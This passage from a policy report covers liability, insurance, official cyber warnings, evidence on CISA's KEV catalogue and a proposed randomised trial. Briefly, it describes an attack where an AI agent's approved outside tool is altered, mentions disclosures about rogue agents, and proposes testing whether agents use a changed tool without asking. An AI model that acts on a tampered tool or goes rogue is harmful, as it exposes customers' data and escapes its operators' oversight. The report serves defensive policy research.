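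If several companies are responsible for the same damage under the GDPR, each may have to pay the claimant in full and can then recover the others' shares from them. If the toolmaker had hosted the tool and processed the records for the firm, the firm would also be liable to its customers for the toolmaker's failures.

The Product Liability Directive would matter more if the altered tool had wiped a self-employed customer's family photographs from the same computer. The customer could claim compensation from both the firm and the toolmaker without proving that either was careless, and the attacker's involvement would not reduce what the two companies owed. A firm that built the tool into its agent could normally recover the money from the toolmaker, unless the toolmaker was a small company and the firm had waived that right in their contract.

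Companies can divide business losses in advance. ActuIA reports that JPMorgan leaves losses from an AI agent with the customer. The joint guidance advises organisations to define in their policies who is legally accountable and who is responsible for errors, but an internal policy does not bind a customer or toolmaker that has not agreed to it.

### What insurers cover

Insurers have started to write policy terms that specifically exclude or cover AI risks. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley had earlier drafted a much broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and directors' decisions. The cyber insurer Coalition, however, announced wording in 2024 that counts a security failure caused by AI as an insured event. Since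 2025, some Lloyd's insurers have also covered losses when an AI product performs badly.

The invoicing firm should therefore compare each policy with a specific event. A cyber policy for "unauthorised access" would probably cover losses from the altered tool. It might not cover a payment the agent sent to the wrong supplier without any attack, because nobody gained access. The firm might expect its professional liability policy to cover that mistake, but an AI exclusion could rule it out.

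An official statement about who carried out an attack can matter more to an insurer than the name of the technique. Since 2023, Lloyd's has required stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's security or its ability to function. An ordinary theft of invoices falls far below that threshold, even if the attackers worked for a government.

Insurers also ask about precautions before they sell a policy, so voluntary advice can become a condition of cover. In 2022, the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a policy because the customer had misstated its use of multi-factor authentication, and the customer agreed to the cancellation. A firm that tells an insurer it reviews tool updates should be able to prove that it does.

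### Whether warnings punish the people who receive them

For this reason, some organisations dislike being warned. After CISA's November alert, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compared the government to a weather station, but said that once alerted, organisations "may have to answer for what they did in response" (Zurier (2026), in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks*).

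The concern is strongest for small organisations. A water utility with two technicians cannot adopt every recommendation, and after an attack a lawyer can find one that it missed. In hindsight, that recommendation looks more important than it did when it arrived among hundreds of others. If fear of liability led organisations to stop reading alerts or recording their decisions, warnings could make security worse.

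Negligence depends on what was reasonable given the cost, and the law treats a published alert as something a utility should have known about, even if nobody there opened it. A utility that refuses to read alerts therefore still faces most of the liability, without the protection of having read them. Framework defences like Ohio's deal with the hindsight problem better than fewer warnings would, because companies know in advance what will count as enough. States could improve these defences by listing a few agent controls that small organisations can afford.

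A utility or a small software firm can write a dated note for each alert that concerns a product it uses, recording what it did, what it postponed and why. A claimant may later obtain the note. The note will help an organisation that made a sensible choice with limited money, but hurt one that recognised a serious danger and did nothing.

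## Measuring whether an official category changes behaviour

Dated notes would also help researchers, who rarely know what an organisation would have done without a warning. The best evidence on whether warnings change behaviour concerns CISA's KEV catalogue. Organisations fix vulnerabilities listed there faster than unlisted ones, and federal agencies, for which the catalogue's deadlines are compulsory, meet them more often than other organisations do. Nobody appears to have shown how much of the extra speed comes from the listing itself, and the evidence on AI agents is weaker still.

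### What would count as an effect

| Possible effect | Measure | Comparison it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster repair | Share of affected systems still unrepaired after 14 and 28 days | Unlisted flaws that are equally severe, already exploited and have a patch |
| Fewer incidents | Confirmed incidents per 1,000 organisations | Similar organisations that the category did not reach, before and after |
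| More reports | Reports as a share of incidents that someone else detected | The same kind of incident before the category existed |
| Different purchases | Share of new contracts with a relevant term, and how often buyers check it | Similar contracts from buyers outside the rule |
| Only new vocabulary | Policies use the new term, but tests find the same permissions and approvals | The same organisations before publication |

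A rise in reports is the hardest of these to interpret, because it can result from more attacks, better detection or more willingness to report. Buyers can also change their purchases more than a rule requires, as one company did when it replaced Claude in work that the Pentagon's designation did not cover.

### How fast organisations fix listed vulnerabilities

*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) is the most detailed comparison, though it is now dated. It used the security-ratings company Bitsight's scans of internet-facing systems at more than a million organisations, which could detect about a fifth of the vulnerabilities in the catalogue. The study applied survival analysis, a method from medicine that also counts cases still open when the study ends, because a simple average of completed repairs would leave out the slowest ones. Organisations took 174 days to fix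 half of the listed vulnerabilities and 621 days to fix half of the others.

Severity explains part of that gap. Nearly 60% of the listed vulnerabilities in the sample had a "critical" score, compared with 30% of the unlisted ones. At critical severity, organisations fixed listed vulnerabilities 2.6 times faster than unlisted ones. At high severity they fixed them 1.8 times faster, and at medium severity there was almost no difference.

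Edwards also found that federal agencies fixed 63% more listed vulnerabilities by CISA's deadline than other organisations did, a difference of about 15 percentage points. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies fixed 53.6% on time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Size may explain some of the difference, since large organisations generally fixed flaws faster and many agencies are large.

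*KEV Catalog Reaches 1000* (Goldstein, Cardona and Beardsley) gives CISA's own figures. The share of listed vulnerabilities exposed for 45 days or more fell by 72% in federal agencies, and by 31% among state and local governments and infrastructure operators that used CISA's scanning service but had no compulsory deadline. If federal agencies would otherwise have improved at the same rate as the second group, their share would have fallen to 69% of its starting level. It fell to 28%, which is 59% lower than that.

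That 59% is a rough estimate of what the order added, because the second group had volunteered for scanning, CISA was judging its own programme, and the officials did not give either group's starting level. It does not measure the effect of the listing, because both groups could read the catalogue. According to runZero's *KEVology*, companies and foreign governments have also widely adopted the catalogue, so it is hard to find a comparison group that the listing has not influenced.

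### Other reasons for the extra speed

CISA adds a vulnerability to its catalogue only if there is a patch or another remedy. Some unlisted vulnerabilities have neither, so they would stay open longer even if the catalogue had no effect on behaviour.

Defenders may also be reacting to the attacks. Verizon found in 2024 that attackers typically began scanning for a listed vulnerability five days after its disclosure, compared with 68 days for an unlisted one. A company that sees those scans, or gets an urgent call from its supplier, has a reason to act whether or not CISA lists the vulnerability. Some organisations fix a vulnerability before CISA lists it, so the listing cannot have caused those repairs.

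The listing date is also an imperfect starting point. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) notes that a catalogue records what its maintainer observed and chose to publish, and that CISA's choices reflect federal needs. An entry may appear on the day exploitation began or days later, and the data do not show which.

A fairer study would take vulnerabilities from another public list of exploited flaws, such as ENISA's, and match those that CISA also listed with those it did not, by severity, product and patch date. If repairs sped up only after CISA's listing, the listing would be the likely cause.

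*To Patch or Not to Patch* (2025) cites research in which suppliers released patches sooner when a national response team or similar body disclosed the flaw. This is some evidence that an official source matters before organisations have a patch to install. But the paper notes that little data existed for judging whether CISA's mandates had changed organisations' patching.

### Slower repairs in 2025

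Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations and found that they had fully fixed only 26% of listed vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The median time for a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. These times are not comparable with Bitsight's 174 days because the two companies observed different systems and counted fixes differently.

The main reason seems to be volume. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) describes data that the security company Qualys supplied to Verizon. Cases of a listed vulnerability on a customer's system rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organisations closed more of them in 2025 than ever before, but 35% were still open four weeks after listing, compared with 27% in 2024. The number fixed before listing rose by 30%, but the share fell from 16.6% to 12.1%. Qualys sells automated repair tools, so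 it benefits from Abbasi's conclusion that more staff cannot close the gap.

The catalogue may still be working despite the slowdown, since repairs of unlisted flaws may have slowed even more. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that the slowdown came before the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws. The figures for 2026 could therefore be even worse.

### What auditors found about compulsory directives

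A 2015 directive gave agencies 30 days to fix critical vulnerabilities in internet-facing systems. GAO found that they met the deadline for about 2,500 of 3,600 vulnerabilities (69%) over four years, and that compliance had reached 87% by 2017. The Department of Homeland Security confirmed the repairs with its own scans, so these figures are better evidence than agencies' own reports. In April 2021, CISA adopted a risk-based method for checking such reports, as GAO had recommended.

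The Interior Department did much worse with the KEV catalogue. *The U.S. Department of the Interior Information Systems at Increased Risk* (2025), a report by the department's inspector general, found 9,384 listed vulnerabilities at least 30 days overdue in July 2023, on a network of about 201,000 devices. Two offices said they had accepted or were about to accept the risk of some of them, which the directive did not allow.

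The number at least a year overdue rose from 411 to 4,634 in twelve months, partly because the catalogue was new. CISA created it in November 2021 and gave agencies two weeks or six months to fix its first entries, so most of those deadlines only became a year old during the period the inspectors studied.

Differences between the department's bureaus are more informative, because every bureau had the same deadlines. The Bureau of Land Management owned 19% of the devices but had half of the vulnerabilities that were a year overdue, which it blamed on "priorities and lack of resources". The National Park Service owned 27% of the devices and had 8% of those vulnerabilities. It had added its own scanning tools, which may have helped.

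The IRS, the tax agency, had between 494 and 5,976 overdue listed vulnerabilities at various points in late 2022, according to MeriTalk. It accepted all four recommendations in *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities That Remain Unremediated* (2023), an audit by the Treasury's tax inspector general (TIGTA). The Commerce Department set up a programme for outsiders to report flaws, as another CISA directive required. On a checklist, this would have counted as compliance, but MeriTalk reports that auditors found the programme "not fully effective".

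Comparisons between countries can add only a little. *The Coverage Gap* (2026) compares rules on email security, but its American figures cover about 440 agency domains and come from the government's own compliance statistics, while its Chilean figures cover 915 public and private organisations.

New deadlines that apply from 7 December will allow a better test. CISA (2026) replaced two older directives in June, making some deadlines much shorter and others longer. For example, an agency used to have 15 days to fix any critical flaw on an internet-facing system, but will have 60 if the flaw is unlisted, hard to exploit automatically and limited in impact. If deadlines drive repairs, the same agency should fix flaws faster where deadlines have shortened and more slowly where they have lengthened.

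Researchers should end the "before" period on 10 June, when CISA announced the change, because agencies may have started early. The IRS, for example, signed a memo with new repair timelines two weeks later (IRS, 2026), although the timing alone does not prove the directive prompted it. Cloud suppliers would make a poor comparison group because FedRAMP made matching rules compulsory for them by the same date.

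### Whether buyers use SBOMs

When someone announces a flaw in a common component, researchers could measure how long buyers with SBOMs take to name their affected products and how many they miss, then compare them with similar buyers without SBOMs. Counting SBOMs would be less useful and reveal little, because a supplier can deliver one that nobody opens.

SBOM rules have not yet been shown to produce lists that buyers use. The main rules do not yet allow a clear test, because the EU's requirement has not started and American agencies can choose whether to ask for SBOMs.

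DOI OIG could not confirm that the Interior Department had a complete inventory of its internet-facing systems, and found that the department relied on CISA's scans to identify them. An organisation in that position could learn from an SBOM that a product contains a flawed component and still not know where the product is running.

### AI agents since May 2026

Nobody appears to have isolated how the joint guidance affected agents' permissions, inventories or approvals. The six agencies published it to everyone at once, which left no obvious comparison group. NSA's sheet on MCP and the AI companies' disclosures about rogue agents followed within months, so a survey that found tighter permissions in December than in April could not show that the guidance caused the change.

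The responses to NIST that Riggs and colleagues summarised came before the guidance, and wanting guidance is different from using it.

GAO's November 2026 assessment has a similar limit. GAO reviewed documents, interviewed specialists and held a multi-day expert meeting, so the assessment is good evidence of the obstacles experts see, but its highlights include no count of organisations that changed how they run agents. The experts named insufficient data sharing as a key challenge, and without shared data nobody can tell whether incidents are falling. GAO also found no widely accepted criteria for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defence.

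A survey could still get better evidence by requesting dated records, such as each removal of an agent's permission since January, than by asking managers whether they "follow" the guidance. A jump in these removals shortly after 1 May, mainly in organisations whose staff had read the guidance, would be modest evidence of an effect.

### What a new category costs

Each new category takes time to read and map to existing rules. The invoicing firm might have to describe the same log of tool calls three times, for SP 800-53, the European standard and a customer's contract. GAO lists harmonising cybersecurity requirements among its 16 policy options. Counting the hours suppliers spend on duplicate descriptions would be a simple way to measure this burden.

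Issuing more warnings does not add staff to act on them. CIS's *Security Stagflation* describes a rise in security signals without a rise in repairs per worker, and cites Verizon's finding that the median organisation faced about 50% more critical vulnerabilities than a year earlier. Staff may have started ignoring warnings, which is known as alert fatigue, or they may be reading every alert and running out of time to make repairs. Fewer alerts would help in the first case but would not increase repairs in the second.

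Naming a threat can also draw attention away from unnamed ones. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) models defenders who divide a fixed repair budget between listed flaws and a queue ordered by score. In the model, attackers see the rule for dividing the budget and choose which flaws to exploit, so a rule that looks best on past attacks may do worse once attackers adapt.

In a related case, outside security researchers did shift their attention. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) examines Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected American firms early access to a model that finds software flaws. Outside researchers who had worked only on those firms' code then reported 57% fewer flaws in it and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. This shift probably helped the other companies, but a new threat category could do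 harm if it led defenders to neglect other threats.

### A trial of a new category

Suppose CISA planned to recognise the invoicing engineer's threat, a tool that changes after a customer has approved it. CISA could test the category before publishing it, using volunteers that run agents with outside tools. It would assign them at random to three groups:

1. One group receives nothing for three months.
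2. Another receives a one-page notice that advises firms to require new approval whenever a tool changes.
3. The last receives the same notice with the official name and number of the category.

Comparing the last two groups would isolate the effect of the official label, which ordinary before-and-after studies cannot do. CISA would send the full notice to everyone after three months, or immediately if attackers began using the method.

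Assessors should measure the outcome by testing behaviour. Mosk warns that a supplier's release of a fix does not show that users installed it. Likewise, a revised policy does not show that an agent's approvals changed. An assessor would give each firm a harmless test tool, wait for approval, change the tool's description and record whether the agent used it without asking anyone.

The sample size depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. Suppose 20% of firms would block the changed tool anyway and the label should raise this to 30%. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, each group needs:

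n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 291 firms

Firms that use the same agent product should be in the same group, because its developer might change the product for all of them. With five firms per product and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, the number needed per group rises by 40% to 408. If a fifth of firms drop out, CISA would need to recruit 510 per group, or 1,530 in total. Detecting a rise of only five points would take about 1,900 per group, so a smaller trial that found no effect would rule out only a large one.

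Actual thefts are too rare to be the main outcome. If 1% of firms suffered one each year and the category halved that rate, a year-long trial would need about 4,700 firms per group before those adjustments. The assessor should also test one control that the notice does not mention, such as whether access tokens expire. If that control got worse at firms with the official label, the category would have strengthened one defence but weakened another.
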